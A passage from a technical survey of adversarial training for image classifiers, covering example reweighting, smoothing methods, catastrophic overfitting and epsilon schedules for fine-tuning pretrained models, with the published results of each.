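### Weighting examples instead of changing the attack

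A trainer can also attack every image at full strength and change how much each one counts. MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training, 2020) gives more weight to images that the model finds hard without any attack. Its loss has the form

$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(f(x'), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)\,\big(1-f(x)_y\big)$$

The first term is a version of cross-entropy that also penalises confidence in the most likely wrong class. The second is the consistency term from TRADES, multiplied by one minus the model's confidence in the true class on the clean image. An image with 95% confidence gets a factor of 0.05, and one with 20% gets 0.8, which is sixteen times as large.

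In Yang and Xu's table, MART gains six points of AutoAttack accuracy over standard training on CIFAR-10 and loses four points of clean accuracy. The gain and loss for TRADES are almost the same. On SVHN, MART is three points better than standard training under PGD but one point worse under AutoAttack, so the PGD figure overstates its benefit.

GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training, 2021) weights images by their distance from the boundary, which it estimates by counting the PGD steps κ, out of $K$, needed to fool the model:

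$$w = \tfrac12\Big(1+\tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\Big)$$

With λ = 0 and ten attack steps, GAIRAT gives a weight of almost 1 to an image that the model already misclassifies, 0.5 to one that takes five steps to become misclassified, and about 0.00005 to one that is still classified correctly after all ten. It then rescales the weights within each batch. The images that are hardest to attack therefore have almost no influence on training.

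GAIRAT's first results under PGD were strong, but Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues (2021) found a weakness by multiplying the model's raw scores by a constant before computing the PGD gradient. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 55% to 44% for a model trained without extra data. Rescaling doesn't change the model's predictions, so the original attack had been following a poor gradient. The cause may resemble the one suspected in CAT20. Small raw scores give the wrong classes similar probabilities, and multiplying the scores makes the highest-scoring wrong class stand out.

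AutoAttack results also show no clear benefit from the weighting. RobustBench lists a GAIRAT WideResNet-28-10, trained with extra images, at 89.36% clean and 59.64% robust accuracy. An earlier entry with the same architecture and extra images, but without GAIRAT's weights, has 89.69% and 59.53%.

MART and GAIRAT emphasise the same images that friendly training and DAAT treat gently. Ge, Li and colleagues, in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, set out to resolve this contradiction. They scored each training image by a running average of the probability that the model gave its true class under attack:

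$$c_t = \alpha\,c_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,f(x')_y$$

Images with low scores are the hard ones, and people also find many of them confusing. Ge and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and, from epoch 50, changed the weight of the TRADES consistency term for only the hardest or only the easiest 30% of images. Lowering the weight on hard images increased clean accuracy more, and reduced robustness less, than lowering it on easy images. Raising the weight on easy images increased robustness more, and reduced clean accuracy less, than raising it on hard images.

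This supports treating hard images gently and counts against MART's and GAIRAT's approach. The weight fell from 6 to 4 for hard images but from 6 to 1 for easy ones, so the experiment compares the rates at which clean and robust accuracy trade off, not the effects of equal changes in weight. Ge and colleagues used the finding to design a method that ranks all the images by difficulty and raises the weight steadily from the hardest to the easiest.

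### Interpolation, pixel weights and adaptive smoothing

Ye and colleagues' own method, from 2024, tries to avoid the weak examples of MMA and CAT20 by making each attack cross the boundary by a set amount. It runs one full PGD attack and then looks for a suitable point on the line between the clean image $x$ and the attacked image $x^{\text{pgd}}$:

$$x(\alpha) = \alpha\,x^{\text{pgd}} + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

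The search looks for the α at which the attack oversteps by ρ, with the overstep measured much as in DAAT but using the model being trained. It halves the interval for α three times. If the overstep reaches ρ at α = 0.6, for example, the search tests 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625 and returns 0.625, which reduces an attack at 8/255 to one at 5/255. If the full attack never oversteps by ρ, α ends at 1 and the attack keeps its full strength. The search needs only three extra forward passes, without gradients, while IAAT needs whole extra attacks. The correction also applies immediately, whereas DAAT applies it one epoch late.

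The loss includes both the shortened attack and the full-strength one. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the full-strength attack has 60% of the weight in the consistency term, which limits how much examples from the shortened attack can reduce robustness. The radius rises from zero to 10/255 by epoch 70 and then drops to 8/255.

Ye and colleagues designed the method for datasets with few labels. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images and a WideResNet-28-5, it raised the clean accuracy of robust self-training from 82.65% to 83.31% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.68% to 51.21%, averaged over three runs. Interpolation alone reached 82.78% and 50.90%, a gain about the size of the variation between runs. The largest gain was on SVHN, where combining the method with another raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.00% to 53.21%, but the baseline there was unstable.

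They also tested it on CIFAR-10 with all the labels, using the WideResNet-28-5:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.59% | 55.50% | 50.63% |
| TRADES, friendly | 84.23% | 55.21% | 50.70% |
| TRADES, interpolation and radius schedule | 84.65% | 56.86% | 50.99% |

DAAT adds two points of clean accuracy to TRADES, but friendly adversarial training had already achieved most of that gain in 2020. On a ResNet-18, friendly adversarial training reaches 83.44% clean accuracy and 49.92% AutoAttack accuracy, nearly the same as the published figures for TRADES with DAAT.

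*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), varies the perturbation radius within each image. In a preliminary experiment, they divided images into quarters and trained with a radius of 6/255 in one quarter and 12/255 in the others. Moving the smaller radius from the bottom right to the top left raised clean accuracy from 76.77% to 78.00% and PGD accuracy from 46.75% to 47.69%, although it covered the same area in both cases.

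The PART method uses a map of the regions that most influence the model's decision. During adversarial training, pixels in these regions can change by up to 8/255, and the rest by up to 7/255. The first 20 epochs use standard training because an untrained model can't yet produce a useful map. The results below are averaged over three runs, and AutoAttack could change every pixel by up to 8/255.

| Data, network and base method | Without PART: clean / AutoAttack | With PART: clean / AutoAttack |
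|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, standard | 82.58% / 41.63% | 83.42% / 41.74% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, TRADES | 78.16% / 45.05% | 79.36% / 45.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, MART | 76.82% / 45.10% | 78.67% / 45.19% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18, standard | 91.06% / 45.48% | 93.14% / 45.67% |
| TinyImageNet, WideResNet-34-10, standard | 43.51% / 10.53% | 44.87% / 10.76% |

PART raises clean accuracy by one or two points without lowering robust accuracy. Because it weakens the attack overall, a uniform radius slightly below 8/255 might account for part of the clean gain, but the main comparisons don't include that control. Lowering PART's smaller radius from 7/255 towards 4/255 raised clean accuracy further but slightly reduced robustness.

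Later work has adapted the loss rather than the attack. *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness* (Li and Spratling, 2025) adjusts the smoothing of the loss to each training example, with more smoothing for vulnerable images. Like MART, this puts extra emphasis on those images, but it doesn't require a stronger attack on them.

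## Other kinds of smoothing: activations, labels, inputs and weights

H-SAT and P-SAT try to smooth the training loss by making early attacks easier. Other methods smooth it while keeping the attacks at full strength, and they differ in what they change:

| Method | What it changes | What becomes smoother |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth activations | The function inside each unit of the network | The network's outputs, as the input or the weights change |
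| Softened labels | The probabilities the model should output | The loss, mainly as the weights change |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | The weights at which training computes its gradient | The adversarial loss, as the weights change |
| ISEAT | Those weights, plus a penalty on unstable scores | The raw scores, as the input and the weights change |

### Smooth activation functions

A ReLU unit passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, argue that this jump harms adversarial training, which uses gradients both to build the attack and to update the weights. Their method shares its name with Sitawarin and colleagues' but is unrelated. One of their replacements for ReLU is the parametric softplus:

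$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\big(1+e^{\alpha x}\big), \qquad f'(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

At α = 10, the slope rises gradually from 0.27 at $x=-0.1$ to 0.73 at $x=0.1$.

To see which use of the gradient matters more, they first kept ReLU for computing outputs and used the softplus slope only for computing gradients. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet against one-step PGD at 4/255 and tested them with 200-step PGD:

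| Where training used the smooth slope | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| In the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| In the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| In both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Better gradients in the attack produce harder training images, whereas a curriculum starts with easier ones. As usual with harder images, robustness rose and clean accuracy fell. Better gradients in the weight updates improved both clean and robust accuracy and lowered the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59, so poor optimisation seems to cause part of the loss of clean accuracy in robust models. Doubling the training time raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8.

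Replacing ReLU entirely helped more. With SiLU, which multiplies $x$ by $1/(1+e^{-x})$, the network reached 69.7% clean and 42.3% robust accuracy. SiLU also responds to negative inputs, which might have explained the gain, so Xie and colleagues tested a smooth function that is zero for all negative inputs. With that function, the network still reached 69.4% clean and 40.3% robust accuracy.

The results on CIFAR-10, measured with AutoAttack, were less consistent. Softplus raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy by 2.3 points at similar clean accuracy, but SiLU and another smooth function, ELU, did worse than ReLU even on the training images. A smooth activation therefore doesn't guarantee better training. It also can't remove the gradient jumps in Liu and colleagues' bound, which arise when the worst-case image moves.

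### Softened labels

Label smoothing in its usual form moves a share $s$ of the true class's 100% probability to all $K$ classes equally:

$$\tilde y = (1-s)\,y + \frac{s}{K}$$

With ten classes and $s=0.1$, the true class gets a probability of 91% and every other class gets 1%. Training then no longer pushes the model towards complete confidence on attacked images, which may partly resemble another class. But treating all the wrong classes equally is unrealistic, because an attacked image of a cat is more likely to resemble a dog than a truck.

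*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* gets more realistic labels from the model itself. Its method, ADR, keeps a running average of the model's weights and uses the averaged model as a teacher. It divides the teacher's raw scores by a temperature τ before turning them into probabilities $P_t$, and mixes these with the original label:

$$\tilde y_i = \lambda_i P_t(x_i) + (1-\lambda_i)\,y_i, \qquad \lambda_i = \lambda - \big(\max_k P_t(x_i)_k - P_t(x_i)_{y_i}\big)$$

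ADR sets $\lambda_i$ to zero if the formula gives a negative value. Suppose λ = 0.8 and the teacher gives a deer image 50% for bird and 30% for deer. The teacher's mistake lowers $\lambda_i$ to 0.6, and the new label is 58% deer and 30% bird, so the true class still has the highest probability. On CIFAR-10, λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 during training and τ falls from 2.5 to 2, so the labels depend more on the teacher as it improves. The attack uses the softened labels too.

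| Data, network and base method | Without ADR: clean / AutoAttack | With ADR: clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, standard | 82.52% / 48.81% | 82.41% / 50.38% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, TRADES | 82.95% / 50.10% | 83.40% / 51.02% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10, standard | 85.15% / 52.12% | 84.67% / 53.25% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, standard | 55.81% / 24.95% | 56.10% / 26.87% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10, standard | 61.12% / 28.45% | 59.76% / 29.35% |

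ADR adds one or two points of robust accuracy and leaves clean accuracy roughly unchanged, except on the wide networks, where it falls. Some of the gain may come from reduced robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18, robust accuracy fell by 5.6 points between the best and the last epoch without ADR, and by 3.2 points with it.

Averaging the weights also helps when the labels are unchanged. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the averaged weights of a standard run reached 83.71% clean and 49.93% robust accuracy. With ADR, the averaged weights reached 82.89% and 50.85%, so softening the labels raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points.

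### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) flattens the loss directly by attacking the weights as well as the images. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, add a second maximisation to the usual objective:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma\|\theta_l\|} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta+v, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

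The limit on the weight change $v$ applies to each layer $l$ in proportion to the size of its weights. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network therefore doesn't affect it, unlike the Hessian eigenvalues that Sitawarin and colleagues used to measure flatness. Each update has four steps:

1. Attack the batch with ten-step PGD.
2. Move the weights a small distance, 0.5% of their size in the main tests, in the direction that raises the loss on the attacked batch.
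3. Compute the gradient at the shifted weights.
4. Return to the original weights and apply that gradient.

This favours flat minima, where the shift raises the loss less. The extra steps add about 8% to the training time. The table gives results for WideResNets on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Base method | Without AWP: clean / AutoAttack | With AWP: clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.07% / 52.60% | 85.57% / 54.04% |
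| TRADES | 84.65% / 53.08% | 85.36% / 56.17% |
| MART | 84.17% / 51.10% | 84.43% / 54.23% |
| Robust self-training with extra images | 89.69% / 59.53% | 88.25% / 60.05% |

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) mainly improves robustness, and it sometimes raises clean accuracy and sometimes lowers it. It also nearly stops robust overfitting. After 200 epochs, a PreActResNet-18 trained with AWP had 54.73% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 44.44% for one trained without it.

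A flat loss alone did not ensure high robust accuracy. Of the methods that Wu and colleagues compared before introducing AWP, stopping standard training early gave the flattest loss but not the highest robust accuracy, because the model hadn't yet learned to resist attacks on its training images. Quadrupling AWP's weight perturbation to 2% also flattened the loss but made the model less robust. Random weight changes flattened the loss only when they were more than a hundred times as large as AWP's, and changes that large disrupted training.

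### Uneven vulnerability and ISEAT

Adversarial training minimises an average over images, which can fall while some images become easier to attack. Suppose an attack raises the loss by 0.5 on each of two images. If further training changes these increases to 0.1 and 0.7, the average increase falls from 0.5 to 0.4, but the second image becomes more vulnerable. Li and Spratling call this a robust shortcut.

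Li and Spratling measured an image's vulnerability as the amount by which the attack raises its loss. While they trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, average vulnerability rose for the most vulnerable tenth of training images and fell below zero for the least vulnerable tenth. In the most robust version of the network, PGD could fool the model within the perturbation radius on about 20% of training images, and on about 5% it needed only a third of that radius. About half of the images withstood twice the radius. For 14%, the prediction stayed the same however far the image was moved along the attack's direction, even when people could no longer recognise it. They call this disordered robustness, and their method doesn't eliminate it.

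Li and Spratling tested whether uneven vulnerability contributes to robust overfitting by fine-tuning a trained model with a penalty on score changes for only the most vulnerable 10% of each batch. Vulnerability became more even, and robust accuracy under 50-step PGD reached 55.95%, compared with 51.78% for standard training. Clean accuracy fell as the penalty grew. The penalty also smooths the model directly, so the experiment doesn't prove that unevenness causes overfitting. In an earlier version of the work, *Improved Adversarial Training Through Adaptive Instance-wise Loss Smoothing* (2023), they concede that a large enough network could overfit every image equally.

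Their full method, instance-adaptive smoothness enhanced adversarial training (ISEAT), combines AWP with a penalty on every image:

$$L(\theta+v,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i) + \lambda\,w_i\,\big\|z_{\theta+v}(x_i+\delta_i) - z_\theta(x_i)\big\|_2^2, \qquad w_i = 1-\frac{r_i}{m}$$

Here $z_\theta(x)$ is the list of raw class scores. The penalty compares the scores for the clean image at the original weights with those for the attacked image at the shifted weights, so it limits sensitivity to both changes. The weight $w_i$ depends on the image's vulnerability rank $r_i$, counted from 0, in a batch of $m$ images. In a batch of 128, the most vulnerable image gets a weight of 1 and the least vulnerable gets 1/128. Using ranks keeps the sum of these weights constant as the model grows more robust. On all datasets except SVHN, λ stays at zero until the learning rate first drops, because smoothing at a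 high learning rate harmed both clean and robust accuracy.

The results are averages over three runs:

| Data and network | Standard: clean / AutoAttack | ISEAT: clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.90% / 53.42% | 86.02% / 56.54% |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 56.15% / 25.12% | 53.19% / 28.17% |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | 90.55% / 47.48% | 91.08% / 54.04% |
| TinyImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | 46.39% / 18.17% | 48.26% / 20.55% |

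Robust accuracy rose by 2.4 to 6.6 points. Clean accuracy changed little on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, rose on TinyImageNet and fell by three points on CIFAR-100. Training takes about 18% longer.

Most of the gain comes from smoothing over inputs and weights together, and little comes from adapting to individual images. When Li and Spratling fine-tuned one CIFAR-10 model in different ways, smoothing over inputs alone gave 84.10% clean and 54.50% robust accuracy, and smoothing over weights alone gave 86.04% and 55.26%. Smoothing over both gave 85.63% and 56.46%, and still gave 85.15% and 56.20% when every image had the same penalty weight. The results are therefore weak evidence in the dispute over whether to treat hard images gently or strictly.

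### Catastrophic overfitting in one-step training

Training against a one-step attack takes much less compute than training against PGD, but it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the model stays robust to the one-step attack used in training while its accuracy under multi-step attacks collapses. The collapse is abrupt, unlike robust overfitting, which is gradual. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch.

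The two-pixel example from the start shows how this can happen. FGSM reached a point with a loss of 0.4, although a loss of 4.0 was possible within the radius. A model trained only on FGSM images can lower its training loss by bending the loss surface so that one large step lands at a point with low loss. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under FGSM jumped as accuracy under PGD collapsed, around epoch 13 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

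Researchers haven't agreed on what causes the change. The 2026 study of weight drift finds that the weights move in a direction that isn't reflected in the training loss. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) argues that the model comes to treat the one-step perturbation as a trigger, like the hidden pattern in a backdoor attack. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the model loses almost all the features that several classes share, and links robust overfitting to a milder loss of these features. These accounts may describe different aspects of the same event.

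According to Teymourian and colleagues, the usual remedies add random noise before the attack step, adjust the step size or penalise irregular responses. *Fast is better than free* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) showed that a random start can prevent the collapse, but at a radius of 8/255, robust accuracy still fell to 0% when the step size exceeded 11/255. The paper also proposed occasionally running PGD on a training batch and stopping training when accuracy against PGD suddenly drops.

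### Why sparse attacks need a smoother loss

These remedies don't work well against sparse attacks, which change a few pixels by any amount. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a one-step sparse attack. The model correctly classified 77.5% of clean images and 90.4% of images perturbed by the one-step attack, but none under Sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of sparse attacks, when the attacker could change 20 pixels. Shrinking the one-step perturbation didn't reveal this weakness. Accuracy never fell below 69% because the one-step attack perturbed the wrong pixels, which adjusting its step size can't correct.

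The theory extends Liu and colleagues' bound. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the worst perturbations at weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Then

$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta \mathcal L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + L_{\theta x}\|\delta_1-\delta_2\| + 4L_\theta$$

The constants now describe the raw scores, and $L_\theta$ limits how fast these scores change with the weights. The two perturbations can be much farther apart for sparse attacks. On a CIFAR-10 image, two perturbations of 8/255 are at most about 3.5 apart in straight-line distance, while two sparse perturbations that each change a different set of 20 colour pixels can be about 11 apart.

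The paper proposes two ways to smooth the loss. Soft labels lower the limit on the loss's slope, which is

$$2L_\theta\sum_{i\in S_+} y_i$$

where $S_+$ contains the classes whose probability rises when the weights change. An ordinary label puts all its weight on one class, so the sum can be 1. A softened label spreads its weight over all classes, whose probabilities can't all rise together, so the sum stays below 1. Mixing the clean loss with the adversarial loss, with a share α for the adversarial part, instead reduces the possible jump in the gradient to $\alpha L_{\theta x}\|\delta_1-\delta_2\| + 2(1+\alpha)L_\theta$. This bound is loose. At α = 0 there is no attack and the gradient of a smooth network can't jump, but the bound still allows $2L_\theta$.

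| One-step training | Robust accuracy, 20 pixels |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% |
| Mixed clean and adversarial loss | 2.6% |
| Soft labels from past predictions | 29.3% |
| Mixed loss and soft labels | 30.3% |
| TRADES loss | 31.0% |
| TRADES loss and soft labels | 61.4% |
| TRADES loss, soft labels and random noise | 63.0% |

Soft labels prevented the collapse, but the mixed loss alone did not. This fits the theory poorly, because the mixed loss reduces gradient jumps, while soft labels leave the bound on those jumps unchanged. The experiments are better evidence that smoothing works in practice than that the theory explains why.

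The best one-step version took 50 minutes to train and had 82.5% clean accuracy. Twenty-step TRADES with the same additions took over five hours and had 82.2% clean and 65.5% robust accuracy. Without the additions, it had 89.8% clean and 61.7% robust accuracy, so smoothing raised robust accuracy by 3.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 7.6 points.

### Smoother loss without more robustness

A smooth loss doesn't by itself make a model robust. Let $g(x)$ be the true class's raw score minus that of its strongest rival. If $g$ is roughly linear within the radius, an attack can lower it by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x g(x)\|_1$, and the image is safe when

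$$\frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla_x g(x)\|_1} > \varepsilon$$

Dividing every score by ten shrinks both the score gap $g$ and its gradient tenfold. The loss becomes flatter, but the same attacks succeed. Smoothing reduces vulnerability only if it shrinks the gradient by a larger factor than the score gap.

Heavy label smoothing can fail this test because it also reduces the target gap. With ten classes, the target gap is 4.5 at $s=0.1$ but only 2.4 at $s=0.5$. ADR's paper warns that excessive smoothing can cause gradient masking, which is also the suspected reason for CAT20's collapse under AutoAttack. Weighting images differently in the loss carries a similar risk. Li and Spratling list GAIRAT at 40.30% under AutoAttack, 13 points below standard training, and the 2023 version of their paper cites this kind of false security as a reason to weight the smoothing penalty instead of the loss.

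ADR, AWP and ISEAT all kept their gains under AutoAttack, so masking is unlikely to explain them. AWP also helped against SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone. Accuracy under SPSA rose from 61.40% to 62.65% with standard training and from 61.10% to 63.85% with TRADES. The evidence for smooth activations on ImageNet is weaker because it comes only from PGD. But accuracy fell from 48.7% at five steps to 42.3% at 200, and to zero at a radius of 16/255, as expected for an unmasked model.

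Smoothing seems to have reduced gradient masking against sparse attacks. A gradient-free search cut the accuracy of the standard 20-step model to 36.2%, while the strongest gradient-based attack left it at 75.3%. For the smoothed one-step model, the figures were 65.4% and 67.2%. Some gap is expected because gradient-free search is well suited to choosing a few pixels, but on the smoothed model the gradient-based attack found nearly as many errors as the search did.

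## Radius schedules for pretrained models and training for several radii at once

Most of the classifiers described so far started training from random weights, which have no learned features for a strong attack to damage. Many people instead fine-tune a pretrained model on a smaller task. A pretrained model has already learned general visual features from a very large set of images, but nearly all widely used ones are accurate without being robust. If fine-tuning begins with full-strength attacks, the model misclassifies almost every training image, and the resulting weight updates can destroy the pretrained features.

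In *Adversarial Fine-tune with Dynamically Regulated Adversary*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned an ordinarily trained model on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, aiming to lose no clean accuracy. Later work instead changes the radius over time.

### How fine-tuning at a fixed radius fails

In September 2025, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues studied the problem in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, using six non-robust pretrained networks: a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional design), two transformers (ViT and Swin), and versions of ViT and ConvNeXt from CLIP. The five tasks were to recognise everyday objects (Caltech), bird species (CUB), dog breeds, car models and aircraft variants, with 100 to 257 classes each.

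With ViT and Swin, even a radius of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and 4/255 lowered it by at least 10%. In the worst cases, clean accuracy fell below 5%. The paper calls this suboptimal transfer. Umrajkar's CLIP models, whose clean accuracy fell to between 1% and 5% under a fixed-strength attack, look like another case.

In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch. At a fixed radius of 4/255, in runs of 50 epochs, it stayed near zero until about epoch 10 on Caltech, about epoch 25 on the cars and after epoch 30 on the aircraft. The longer this delay, the lower the final accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9. The delay may lower final accuracy by leaving fewer epochs for learning, but damage to the pretrained features could also cause both.

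### Epsilon-Scheduling

The proposed remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, multiplies the target radius by a factor that depends on the epoch $t$:

$$\alpha(t) = \min\Big\{1,\; \max\Big\{0,\; \frac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\Big\}\Big\}$$

If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are equal, the factor jumps from 0 to 1 at that epoch.

With $T_1 = 12$ and $T_2 = 37$, the model trains on clean images for 12 epochs, on steadily stronger attacks for the next 25, and at the full radius for the last 13. For a target of 8/255, the radius at epoch 20 is about 2.6/255. A warm-up from scratch is the special case $T_1 = 0$. Ngnawé and colleagues chose both values using Swin on the aircraft dataset, the most severe failure, and kept them for all other experiments. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for the fixed radius and reused those settings for the schedule, so the tuning did not favor the schedule.

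The table shows averages over the six networks. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under ten steps of APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack.

| Task | Fixed, 4/255 | Schedule, 4/255 | Fixed, 8/255 | Schedule, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 65.42% / 43.00% | 81.02% / 48.93% | 50.37% / 25.67% | 75.48% / 33.55% |
| Birds | 47.24% / 23.56% | 77.39% / 34.60% | 19.45% / 5.26% | 70.16% / 17.44% |
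| Dogs | 46.00% / 18.82% | 70.82% / 21.50% | 19.95% / 5.66% | 59.02% / 8.59% |
| Cars | 25.73% / 14.22% | 82.43% / 45.33% | 4.65% / 2.50% | 77.25% / 28.45% |
| Aircraft | 6.37% / 3.47% | 69.23% / 29.82% | 2.58% / 1.77% | 64.83% / 20.52% |

The schedule gave higher clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of network and task, at both radii. At 4/255, the fixed radius gave higher robust accuracy in nine of the 30, all on Caltech, the birds or the dogs, where fixed-radius training had worked reasonably well. With ConvNeXt on the dogs, for example, the schedule raised clean accuracy from 68.90% to 78.39% but lowered robust accuracy from 31.61% to 26.31%. At 8/255, the paper reports that the schedule gave higher robust accuracy in 28 combinations, but its table shows 27. The discrepancy is ResNet-50 on the dogs, where the fixed radius is 0.03 points higher in the table.

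In many of the cases where the schedule won at 8/255, the fixed-radius baseline had learned almost nothing. On the aircraft dataset, no fixed-radius model had more than 4.2% clean accuracy. The largest gains therefore resemble those on MNIST at a radius of 0.45, where an easier start also prevented training from collapsing. On Imagenette, an easy task for a pretrained network, the schedule raised Swin's clean accuracy at 8/255 from 94.19% to 97.50% and its robust accuracy from 66.17% to 69.08%.

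The scheduled Swin models' robustness on cars and aircraft seems genuine, since their robust accuracy was only 0.6 to 1.2 points lower under AutoAttack than under APGD. The other networks have no AutoAttack results.

A robust pretrained model is still far better when available. A ConvNeXt with robust pretraining, fine-tuned on the aircraft dataset at a fixed radius of 4/255, reached 78.30% clean and 62.00% robust accuracy. The non-robust ConvNeXt with the schedule reached similar clean accuracy, 78.40%, but only 38.00% robust accuracy. Applying the schedule to the robust model raised clean accuracy by 1.9 points but lowered robust accuracy by 12.3 points, probably because the 12 clean epochs erased some of its initial robustness.

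### The gradual increase matters most

Ngnawé and colleagues varied the radius schedule for Swin on the cars dataset. Each table cell again shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under APGD at the target radius.

| Clean epochs ($T_1$) | Full radius from epoch ($T_2$) | Target 4/255 | Target 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (fixed) | 60.20% / 31.90% | 6.50% / 3.20% |
| 0 | 30 | 78.40% / 44.70% | 63.30% / 21.80% |
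| 5 | 25 | 81.10% / 48.60% | 74.80% / 26.00% |
| 12 | 12 | 1.90% / 1.40% | 1.30% / 1.30% |
| 12 | 30 | 83.00% / 47.30% | 78.10% / 26.60% |
| 12 | 37 | 84.70% / 43.20% | 78.00% / 23.50% |
| 25 | 50 | 84.30% / 24.80% | 81.00% / 12.10% |

Jumping straight to the full radius after 12 or 25 clean epochs gave the worst results. After 25 clean epochs the model had already learned the task, but the sudden attack permanently destroyed what it had learned, and clean and robust accuracy both ended at 0.80%. *Ignition Phase* made a similar jump on CIFAR-10 without harm, but with a network trained from scratch on ten classes. Pretrained features evidently need a gradual increase in radius, and a gradual increase with no clean phase recovers much of the lost accuracy.

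For these cars, it is better to reach the full radius earlier than in the standard schedule. Reaching it at epoch 30 instead of 37 raises robust accuracy at 4/255 by 4.1 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points. With 25 clean epochs and an increase that lasts until the end of training, robust accuracy at 4/255 drops to 24.80%, and clean accuracy doesn't improve. An automatic version that starts the increase once validation accuracy levels off also prevented the failure, but was usually a few points less robust than the standard schedule.

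### Does "expected robustness" favour the schedule?

The same paper proposes a score that averages accuracy over all radii up to the target $\varepsilon_g$:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g} \mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon \, d\varepsilon$$

The score is the average accuracy over radii from zero to the target, estimated by measuring accuracy at each multiple of 1/255 and interpolating linearly. For a target of 4/255, clean accuracy and accuracy at 4/255 are weighted by one eighth each, and the accuracies at 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255 by one quarter each. The schedule had the higher score in all 30 combinations at both radii, including the nine where it was less robust at 4/255. For ConvNeXt on the dogs dataset, the score rose from 50.61% to 53.19%, while robust accuracy at the full radius fell by 5.3 points.

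A model trained at a smaller fixed radius can get a higher score in the same way. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, report accuracies at five radii for WideResNet-28-10 models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, from which the score can be calculated. Over the range up to 8/255, the model trained at 4/255 scores 67.6% and the one trained at 8/255 scores 67.2%, even though the first model is less accurate under 20-step PGD at 8/255 (39.79% against 45.09%). Ngnawé and colleagues' main results don't include a comparison with a smaller fixed radius, so in the nine disputed combinations we can't tell from the higher score whether the schedule did anything a smaller radius wouldn't have done.

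The score also averages over radii as if the attacker picked one at random, but an attacker who can change each pixel by 8/255 has no reason to stop at 2/255. Ngnawé and colleagues defend the average as more realistic because many inputs in use will be clean or only slightly altered, which is a fair argument for a system under occasional attack. The schedule doesn't always raise the score. For the robust ConvNeXt on the aircraft dataset at 8/255, the score fell from 62.22% to 57.07%. Where fixed-radius training failed outright, the schedule improved both clean and robust accuracy, so the choice of score hardly matters.

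### Strength schedules for language and vision-language models

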